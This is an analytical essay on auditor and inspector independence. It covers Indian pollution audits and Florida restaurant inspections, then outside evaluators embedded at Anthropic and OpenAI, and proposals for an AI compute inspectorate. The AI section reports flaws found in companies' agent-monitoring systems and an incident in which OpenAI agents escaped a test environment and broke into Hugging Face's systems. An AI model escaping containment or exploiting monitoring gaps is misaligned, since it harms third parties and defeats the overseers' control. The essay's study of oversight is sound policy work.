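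Regulators in two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered Gujarat's model, but as of 2019 they still let plants certify their own compliance. In 2025 the national government created a wider audit system. According to Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), its rules bar auditors from having financial or other ties to a plant they audit, but do not address the conflict of interest that arises when the plant pays the auditor. Companies can hire auditors to check their own compliance, and the authorities can also assign auditors. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that the rules also provide for random assignment.

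The body that certifies and disciplines these auditors may itself have a conflict of interest. Hindustan Times' *National Productivity Council to strengthen environmental compliance mechanisms* reports that the government gave the job to the National Productivity Council, which belongs to the department that promotes industry and has the commerce and industry minister as its president. Random assignment would keep a plant from choosing a lenient auditor, but it would not protect a strict auditor from a supervisor who wanted fewer problems for industry.

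### New inspectors at Florida restaurants

In Gujarat, the auditor's pay and the risk of exposure changed along with the auditor. Restaurant inspections in Florida better isolate the effect of changing the inspector. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) studied hygiene inspections there from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors new to a restaurant recorded 27% more violations than those who had inspected it before.

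Capture could explain this gap if returning inspectors had grown friendly with the owners. The gap could also arise if managers tended to send new inspectors to restaurants with problems. Jin and Lee tested and rejected both explanations, and attributed the gap to two other effects.

One reason a new inspector may record more violations is that restaurants adapt to the previous one. If one inspector cares most about refrigerator temperatures and another about dirty floors, a restaurant that always gets the first will keep its refrigerators cold and may neglect its floors. When the second inspector arrives, recorded violations rise, even if both inspectors are equally careful.

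The second effect is that inspectors pay more attention on a first visit. After allowing for differences in inspectors' standards, Jin and Lee found that a new inspector recorded 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. In a 2014 version of the paper, they reported that the gap was larger when the previous inspector had visited the restaurant more often, as expected if attention fades with repetition.

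But the inspection records do not measure attention directly. Returning inspectors may also hesitate to record a long-standing fault because that would reveal they had missed it before, whereas a newcomer can blame the previous inspector. This reluctance would be a form of the self-review threat that IESBA describes for accountants, and rotation would help with it even if returning inspectors were fully alert.

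The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A change of inspector makes restaurants attend to more of the rules if they have adapted to one person's habits, but a better checklist may also help if the problem is inspectors' attention. In *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, Jin and Lee (2013) found that inspectors detected 11% more violations after Florida gave them a handheld device that reminded them of 1,000 possible violations. That is not far below the effect of a new inspector, although the two studies make different comparisons. An inspectorate may therefore be able to restore some lost attention while keeping an experienced inspector who knows the site.

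### Factory audits and a bribery game

Audits of overseas suppliers show a similar pattern. Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply large companies in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Audit teams reported fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before or when the factory paid for the audit. Less experienced and less trained teams also reported fewer violations.

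These results suggest that the best auditor to send is an experienced one who is new to the factory, which favours rotating auditors between sites over limiting their tenure. But the study relied on what auditors wrote down, so it cannot show how many violations each team missed.

In a laboratory experiment, *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy*, Klaus Abbink (2004) observed bribes directly, which none of these field studies did. Volunteers played firms and officials. A firm could offer an official money, and an official who kept it could still choose whether to grant a favour that harmed other participants. Bribes were smaller and harmful favours less common when players changed partners every round than when the same pairs stayed together.

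This directly supports Tirole's argument that secret bargains depend on repeated dealings. But the players were anonymous, so an official could not become known for keeping such bargains. Real inspectors can acquire that reputation, as Gujarat's audit firms did. Rotation probably works less well when the inspected party can find out how the next inspector treated others.

### More violations, greater accuracy or better conduct

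A new inspector may record more violations without finding more real ones. Suppose a familiar inspector records 12 violations at a site, all of them real. A newcomer records 15, but three are mistakes caused by not understanding how the site works. The newcomer's count is 25% higher, though both inspectors found 12 real violations. This result would look the same as a real improvement in studies that only count recorded violations, including those of Florida restaurants and supplier factories.

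Better conduct by a site can also make its inspectors look worse. If the site fixes ten of its twenty violations before the next visit, even a perfect inspector will record only ten, fewer than the familiar inspector did the year before. A manager who judged inspectors by the number of violations they recorded would wrongly conclude that the perfect inspector was lax.

Similarly, in Gujarat, the new system made auditors report pollution more fully but also led some plants to pollute less, so the two effects partly cancelled out in the audit reports. The new system raised pollution recorded in those reports by 0.10 standard deviations. But when the researchers compared auditors' readings with back-checks in the final season, they found that it had reduced under-reporting by 0.21 standard deviations.

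To show that inspectors have become more accurate, a study needs a second measurement close to the first, and to show that conduct has improved, it needs one from someone other than the inspectors whose incentives have changed. The Gujarat trial had both, but most of the audit quality studies described earlier had neither. The comparison of bank supervisors used later bank failures as a partial substitute.

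### From textile mills to treaty inspections

In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported differently depending on who had hired them and whether anyone checked their work. This is the Gujarat result most likely to hold elsewhere. Rotating inspectors would not solve the problem anywhere the inspected party still chooses and pays the replacements. States and large companies can also offer an inspector much more than a textile mill can, so the temptation could be greater.

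Other parts of the trial would be hard to copy. More than 40% of back-check readings under the old system exceeded the legal limit, so a modest number of back-checks was enough to expose dishonest auditors. Treaty inspectors may be looking for violations that are much rarer. Suppose one site in 1,000 has a hidden violation and an inspectorate carries out 200 inspections a year, as the OPCW did at chemical plants in 2024. If it back-checked 20% of them, there would be about a 4% chance each year that any of the 40 back-checks covered a site with a hidden violation. The inspectorate could run back-checks for years without learning whether its inspectors would report a violation.

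An inspectorate could instead create a discrepancy and see whether its inspectors report it. Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work by David Rahman that proposes such tests. With a state's agreement, for example, the inspectorate could mislabel a container at one of the state's sites without telling the inspectors which site. This would test whether inspectors notice and honestly report a minor fault, but not how they would act if a government offered them a large bribe to hide a serious one.

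Back-checks also work only if the evidence is still there when the second team arrives. A mill will probably be running the same boilers ten days after an audit, but a state may be able to move material or delete computer records in that time. It may also refuse to admit the second team. Taking two measurements during the same visit, or leaving a tamper-resistant sensor behind, would reduce these problems, but only at sites the inspectors already know about.

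Random assignment requires a pool of people who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second, and any of them could measure boiler smoke. An inspectorate with three specialists in uranium enrichment has much less choice, and the inspected state may refuse one of them. The inspectorate could still draw at random from the inspectors the state has accepted, which would at least keep the state from choosing which of them visits a particular site.

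The Florida findings apply best to frequent inspections that check for a long list of known faults. Inspectors visit most chemical plants too rarely for their attention to fade in the same way, but a resident inspector who walks the same route every day may be more prone to this than a restaurant inspector. A hostile government could also study an inspector's habits far more closely than a restaurant owner can, which strengthens the case for rotation. But finding a secret activity may depend on noticing that something at a familiar site has changed, and counts of restaurant violations don't show whether a newcomer or a veteran would be better at that.

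Honest reports also might not change a state's behaviour. In Gujarat, pollution fell mainly at the plants most likely to lose their power supply, a penalty the regulator could order itself. The slightly dirty mills had little to fear from accurate reports and did not clean up. A state that expects the IAEA's Board or the Security Council to be divided is in much the same position as those mills.

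## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI choose which outside evaluators may work in their offices, much as Gujarat's mills chose their own auditors under the old system. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the nonprofit that has worked most closely with both companies. Unlike the mills' auditors, it takes no fee for assessing the companies' risks, but it needs their permission to see anything.

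Most earlier evaluators tested AI models over a remote connection. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside teams in testing unreleased models this way with their own methods. A remote tester can see how a model responds but not how the company uses it internally. This has become a serious gap because AI companies now let AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) write code and run experiments on company systems. Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, argue that outsiders can't judge the resulting risks without seeing what the agents are allowed to do and how the company watches them.

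### From one visitor to a standing team

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors its internal agents. METR reported several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic fixed one of them within a day. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer. The assessment was a one-off exercise, with only a tentative plan for a follow-up.

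METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, then carried out two exercises at OpenAI. In the first, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

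The other exercise was an investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and 1.2 million message board entries to review. They could not question the model involved and had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which cost about $400,000 in model use. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

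Reuters reports that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of the extra visits, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If the investigation had ended on schedule, its findings would have been based on the incomplete set.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting an outside team with ongoing access and permissions similar to those of its own risk staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later that month. The one-page accord includes independent evaluation but no details of how it should work.

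Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models during training.

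### What each company allows

The table compares Anthropic's terms for METR with OpenAI's for Apollo, the most detailed of its four arrangements.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length of stay | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
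| Withheld | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Material OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff approved by OpenAI |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR may publicly dispute | Confidential information, with Apollo free to explain the effect |

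METR's terms at Anthropic are broader, but they don't apply to every evaluator there. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier examine a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only the top tier, which METR is in, adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, is in the lowest tier, though Anthropic may expand its rights later.

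OpenAI's terms drew more criticism. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

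Apollo may also publish what it learns from conversations with approved staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but together with the need for approval, it would make Apollo a poor channel for an employee with a private warning. Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, by contrast, take complaints from workers as part of the job.

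METR has some freedom at OpenAI too. It sets its own priorities within the training run it is studying and can revise its tests as it goes. OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary on the announcement, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the evaluators credible and the work valuable but said the terms fell short of Altman's promise. That seems right, since few employees would need permission to talk to a colleague.

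A small team can do only so much, even with generous access. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that six people could not audit a leading AI company, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners with rotating staff. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners but admitted that the comparison was imperfect. A larger problem with the comparison is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

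### Evaluators who depend on access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard better than any company auditor. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models.

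Operational independence is harder to achieve. Both companies choose their evaluators and, according to Mother Jones, OpenAI also approves each team member in many cases. An AI company can reject individual evaluators or switch to another organization, whereas a state can refuse a nuclear inspector but cannot replace the IAEA with another inspectorate. An evaluator that loses its access can no longer do the work its staff care about, so access can serve as a reward even when the company doesn't pay the evaluator. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

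METR and Redwood openly acknowledged this pressure after the Hugging Face investigation. They said they had worried about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. They also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, praised the access they eventually received and said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. Outsiders can't check this last claim without the original text, but evaluators trying to conceal a problem would be unlikely to have volunteered that these pressures affected their report.

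METR's dealings with Anthropic are some evidence that strict evaluators can keep their access. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It said that a staff survey Anthropic had relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR its widest access. This is a single case, and Anthropic had just made a public pledge that would have looked insincere if it had dropped its best-known critic.

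Goodfire has a different conflict of interest. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work, which includes helping to correct unwanted behaviour in models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer gives its owners a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. If Goodfire later assessed a model it had helped to correct, it would also be judging its own work, which IESBA calls a self-review threat.

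### Who controls the report

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But in October, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had been seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. One of these people said that Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have changed by 8 October.

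Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions.

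In the summer monitoring exercise, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected more openness in future. The November terms are better because Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

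Redaction remains the hardest issue because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a company's training method may explain why its model misbehaves and also be valuable to a rival. Anthropic lets METR object publicly to redactions without revealing what was cut, so readers will know that there is a dispute but not who is right. Someone with access to the full text would have to settle it. Charnock and colleagues propose taking serious concerns first to a senior safety official at the company, then to its board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government agency.

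They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a company block publication as long as the evaluator could still disclose that the assessment took place. This might persuade more companies to take part. But a company would have most reason to use it after a bad result, so the published reports would make the industry look safer than it was.

Lawsuits give companies another reason to limit what evaluators write. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach, and Charnock and colleagues warn that courts could also order the release of evaluators' records. The risk is real for OpenAI, which California sued shortly before the company announced its four evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The suit alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

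More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Charnock and colleagues propose minimum conditions, drawing on standards from the AI Evaluator Forum, an evaluators' group. Evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the company and any payment that depends on the result.

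### Rotation, cooling-off and disclosure

That minimum leaves out rotation and cooling-off periods, though Charnock and colleagues discuss both. They suggest evaluators could rotate between successive reviews, and a cooling-off period could cover both the company they assessed and its competitors. Evaluators could also disclose their financial, professional and personal ties, which would make potential bias easier to see and manage.

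The drawbacks Charnock and colleagues list are mostly familiar from other fields: rotation disrupts continuity, and cooling-off periods make recruitment harder. In AI, replacements are also scarce because few organisations can do this work. Excluding everyone who has had ties to a leading AI company would be impractical, because few other people have the expertise, and would also rule out people who know how such companies work. Charnock and colleagues therefore expect disclosure and case-by-case management of conflicts of interest to be particularly important.

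Disclosure is easy and excludes no experts, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. If an evaluator discloses that she worked at OpenAI until last year, readers know to be careful but can't tell whether her history affected the report. Disclosure works best when someone can act on it, for instance by moving her to a different company's assessment.

Charnock and colleagues also recommend continuous assessments, because monitoring systems change so quickly that findings soon go out of date. A continuous assessment has no gap between reviews in which to replace evaluators, so a rotation rule would have to set a fixed length of service. Charnock and colleagues accept that long contact with a company could threaten evaluators' independence, and suggest that the evaluators' non-embedded colleagues could periodically review the findings. These reviewers could notice if the embedded evaluators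 were gradually becoming less sceptical, provided that they see enough of the evidence.

So far, evaluators' familiarity with the companies is probably a smaller problem than their dependence on them for access. Apollo's posting lasts four months, and METR's team had been at Anthropic for about six weeks by the end of November. But METR's posting has no announced end date, and a limit will be easier to agree on before any evaluator becomes hard to replace.

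### When the next site belongs to a rival

Rotating evaluators between AI companies could send one to a direct competitor, and the companies fear that the evaluator would reveal their secrets there. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion include having company employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one AI company from working at another at the same time.

Bank examiners also move between rival banks, and the largest audit firms have clients that compete with one another. The arrangement is harder in AI for two reasons. Government examiners work under secrecy laws and banks cannot turn them away, whereas AI evaluators rely on contracts with companies that can refuse them access. AI secrets can also be easy to remember. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators may pick up unwritten knowledge, such as how engineers improve an agent's performance.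 An evaluator who has seen a useful technique at one company could reveal it to another just by asking why the second company does things differently.

The reported ban would still let evaluators move from one company to another, as long as they did not serve both at once. A company might want a gap between postings so that any secrets had time to go out of date, but this would require more evaluators. In an invented example, three companies each host six evaluators, so there are 18 posts to fill. If evaluators can move straight from one company to another, 18 people are enough. If they serve for a year and then wait six months, each is in a post only two thirds of the time, so 27 people are needed. Two-year postings with the same gap would reduce the number to 23 but double the time each evaluator spends with the same staff.

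Companies can instead show evaluators less. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies, although Anthropic generally tries to share this information, after internal approval, when the need is strong enough. Evaluators who serve only one company might see more of its secrets, but they would depend more on that company and have no others to compare it with.

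One of the main benefits of moving between companies is that an evaluator who has seen two monitoring systems can more easily tell when one is unusually weak. METR keeps part of this benefit as an organisation. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it non-public information and let it publish without their approval. It is now also working at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

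To protect Anthropic's secrets, METR's team at Anthropic works apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This makes leaks less likely, but it also weakens the substitute for rotation that Charnock and colleagues propose, because METR staff outside the team can review only what the team may share. METR could solve this by giving one or two reviewers access to the team's evidence and keeping them off work on rival companies, though this would tie up more of its scarce staff.

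Europe requires companies to replace their whole audit firm periodically. A similar rule that forced METR out of Anthropic after a few years might replace a team that can publish freely with one that can't, because Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. The rule would have to give the successor the same rights from its first day.

Cooling-off periods raise a similar conflict between independence and protecting trade secrets. Barring evaluators from joining the company they assessed protects the public from biased reports, while barring them from joining its competitors protects the company's trade secrets. Evaluators subject to both bans would have few places left to use their skills. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer's own employees may be free to move directly to a competitor, so strict limits on evaluators could make them less of a risk to trade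 secrets than the company's own staff. The evidence from banking and credit ratings suggests that the ban on joining the assessed company matters more for honest reporting.

### What the rules require

Voluntary pledges still determine most of these terms, but some rules already call for independent assessment. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. Outsiders can often do this testing remotely, so a company could comply without letting anyone into its offices.

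Illinois' SB 315 comes closer to a company audit. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also "annually retain a third party" to independently audit their compliance. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal AI use, by default every three months. This gives officials regular information, but the developers write the summaries.

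As Charnock and colleagues quote them, neither the European nor the Illinois provision specifies how long an evaluator may serve or where one may work afterwards. Under the Illinois wording, the developer also hires its own auditor. American company law also has companies hire their own auditors, but it gives the choice to directors who are independent of management. An AI developer could do this without waiting for a new law. A yearly audit would also miss much of what happens between audits. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every three months, because a monitoring system may no longer be in use months after an auditor checked it.

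## How an inspectorate for AI compute could be built

An inspectorate for AI compute would check how many advanced chips a country has, where they are, and whether their owners use them as declared. It would start from the hardware, whereas evaluators inside AI companies examine models and safeguards and see only what the company agrees to show them. No compute inspectorate exists. The closest equivalent is a small group of American export officers who visit foreign buyers to check whether chips and other sensitive goods have ended up where they should.

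### Export checks on chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced AI chips and runs end-use checks on some exports. An officer may check before shipment that the buyer is genuine, and may visit the buyer afterwards to confirm that the goods are there and being used as permitted. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, all but 54 of them after shipment. Officers stationed at American embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks. These figures cover all controlled exports, not just chips.

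If a buyer refuses to let an officer in, BIS rates the check "unverified" and can put the buyer on a watch list that brings extra scrutiny of future licence applications. Buyers who want more American goods therefore have a reason to cooperate. An international inspectorate would lack this leverage unless its member states gave it some say over chip sales.

BIS had 11 posts for these officers in October 2024, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a study of firearms exports, which the same officers also check. By July 2026 it had 25 enforcement officials overseas. In the testimony *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), Kessler, the head of BIS, asked Congress to pay for 65 and said that enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle.

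More officers would not solve every problem. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that in the 2024 fiscal year BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check after shipment, or about one in 10,000. Most of those exports were presumably ordinary goods, so the rate for chips may be higher. Of the 642 checks BIS selected over five years, 99 were still open at the time of the audit, and 23 of those had never taken place. BIS managers learned this only from the audit. In 13 other cases, BIS had left Chinese companies off its watch list despite unsatisfactory results. The officers' reports had little effect in those cases, however independent the officers were, because nobody at headquarters acted on them.

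In countries without a resident officer, according to GAO, BIS sometimes sends a team of its agents for about two weeks to do the checks. These agents know export law but probably not the region, whereas one resident officer told GAO that knowing local business practices had helped them spot suspicious transactions. Otherwise, BIS may ask Commerce Department staff whose main job is to promote American exports. They could introduce an American company to a foreign distributor and later have to check whether that distributor is honest.

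Physical checks also don't detect when someone uses chips remotely from another country. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a licence requirement in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It covers chips going to any data centre that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers. An officer in Malaysia can count the chips in a building and confirm that nobody has moved them. To learn whether a Chinese company is renting them over the internet, the officer would have to examine contracts, ownership records and network traffic.

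### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks, but not to inspect each other's chips. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to the US Treasury secretary (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026, citing CNBC).

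Neither measure lets either country check what the other is doing. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

In the opinion article *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin point to a more basic obstacle, which is that AI companies in the United States and China do not give their own governments the information an incident channel would need. No US federal law specifically requires companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and the main federal body for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. In China, several ministries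 and agencies share supervision of AI. A treaty inspectorate usually starts from what governments declare, so both governments would first have to find out what their companies are doing.

### From counting chips to judging explanations

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and that nobody is using chips in undeclared ways, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one.

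Counting chips is the simplest task. Inspectors would compare each chip's identifier with the owner's declaration and look for signs of tampering. An inspector's familiarity with the site's staff should have little effect on the count, because a second person can repeat it and should get the same answer. But the inspector still has to choose which racks to open, and one who has worked with the site's manager for years may be quicker to believe the manager's claim that a locked room contains only spare cables.

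Seals and cameras need more interpretation. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a server cabinet since the last visit, but technicians will often have broken it for a good reason, such as replacing a failed chip. The inspector has to decide whether the repair log, the camera recording and the staff's explanation are consistent. An inspector who has heard 50 honest explanations can easily accept the next one without checking.

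Comparing declared with observed use is harder still. In one method Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting side repeats parts of a declared training run on a separate set of secured chips to see whether it gets the same results. It also measures, for example, the data centre's power use to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing done.

Inspectors would need judgement to interpret some meter readings. Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 chips, each using 1 kilowatt, and cooling and other equipment normally add 30%. Its meter should read 13 megawatts, but it reads 14. The extra megawatt could come from a hot week that raised the overhead from 30% to 40%, or from about 770 undeclared chips. The best team would include both an inspector who knows how hot weather affects the building's power use and a newcomer, who is more likely to ask for the cooling records.

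Finding undeclared sites is mostly a job for off-site analysts. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari suggest that analysts use power-grid data, chip export records and patterns in cloud use. These analysts may never meet a site's staff, so familiarity with them is less of a danger than pressure from governments that supply intelligence, which was an issue in the dispute over the IAEA's objectivity.

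Inspectors could also learn about violations from people who work in data centres. Baker and colleagues include interviews and whistleblower programmes among their methods, and note that these need little new technology but may fail if the people involved are loyal or good at lying. Rotation makes it harder to build trust, since a worker may confide in an inspector they have known for a year but not in one who arrived last week. A separate reporting office, whose staff do not rotate with the site teams, could maintain these contacts.

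The number of sites that need inspecting depends on whether developers can train a large model efficiently across many small data centres, a question researchers answer differently. Baker and colleagues limit their study to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that developers will be able to spread training this way with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites too. They present this as a deliberately pessimistic assumption. If it is right, a staff of 120 that could keep four inspectors at each of 30 large sites might have to cover 300 sites. It could then make only occasional visits, which would make friendships between inspectors and site staff less likely but would also leave inspectors little time to learn how each site works.

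### Who would employ the inspectors

In 2025, Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, proposed an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. National regulators would oversee AI companies, and the agency would check that the regulators met a common standard. States without a certified system could not receive advanced chips, which would give the agency the kind of leverage BIS has over buyers. Company staff would deal mainly with national regulators, so the risk of overseers becoming too familiar with the companies would be greatest there. Rotating only the agency's own inspectors would not address that risk.

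Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation modelled on the OPCW. It would rely mainly on continuous monitoring. Inspectors would visit sites when the monitoring detected something odd or a member state asked, and would visit the most important facilities routinely. Unusual computing activity could trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because states tend not to demand such inspections when a great power protects the suspected violator. An automatic trigger would also protect the inspectors, since no individual would have to decide whether to offend a powerful government, though whoever sets the trigger's threshold would still be open to pressure.

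Andersson Sundén and colleagues base their case for an international staff on the same treaty data as Chennery and colleagues' count, so neither proposal independently confirms the other. They say that the OPCW's seven-year limit already causes a "brain drain" and want an AI organisation to learn from it. They do not discuss site rotation or cooling-off periods, and they leave how to staff the organisation for later work.

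Other proposals focus on what the inspecting side must be able to establish. Baker and colleagues set out six methods, none of which depends on who employs the inspectors. Three use equipment in or near the chips, and the others are whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence. Harack and colleagues say that choosing what kind of institution should oversee verification is a political decision. In one of their schemes, states would install special-purpose devices in data centres and share a separate data centre that each had verified. Rival states could then trust the equipment without trusting each other's staff, but someone would still have to guard and repair it.

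The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, would create the greatest need for rotation. It would require inspectors or other approved mechanisms to confirm continually that certain chips stayed off (see Section 1). An inspector who watches idle machines for months risks boredom as well as familiarity, and occasionally planting a fault would help show whether inspectors were still paying attention.

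Another option is mutual whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese officials would inspect the staff, code, experiments and chips at each other's AI laboratories. This could detect violations that a chip count would miss, such as a dangerous experiment run on a permitted number of chips. As with the inspectors at Votkinsk, each inspector's own government would want to hear about violations, so the host would find it hard to win the inspector over.

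The larger danger is espionage, and rotation makes it worse. Suppose each side keeps ten inspectors in the other's laboratory for ten years. With two-year postings, 50 foreign officials would learn how the laboratory works, and with five-year postings only 20 would. A host that feared espionage more than leniency would want inspectors to stay longer. Rotation is therefore least useful in whole-lab inspection, which is probably also the arrangement that the two governments would find hardest to accept.

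### Choosing the rules

The table gives one possible set of rules for an international inspectorate. Most are inferences from other fields, because the AI proposals cover monitoring technology in more detail than terms of employment.

| Choice | Possible rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Contributions from states, fixed for several years | Inference from nuclear safeguards and export checks |
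| Recruitment | Separate hardware inspectors from AI specialists | Inference from the pay gap reported by Andersson Sundén and colleagues |
| Assignment | Draw teams by lot from accepted inspectors | Inference from the Gujarat trial |
| Refusal | Treat silence as consent, and allow no objections once an inspection is announced | Inference from OPCW rules |
| Site rotation | Move inspectors every two years, one at a time | Inference from audits and resident inspectors |
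| Tenure limit | None, or a long one | Criticism of the OPCW's limit by Andersson Sundén and colleagues |
| Cooling-off period | One paid year away from inspected companies | Inference from American bank supervision |
| Back-checks | A second team recounts random racks the same day | Inference from the Gujarat trial |
| Secrecy | Equipment that reveals compliance but not models or code | Proposed by Baker and colleagues and Harack and colleagues |

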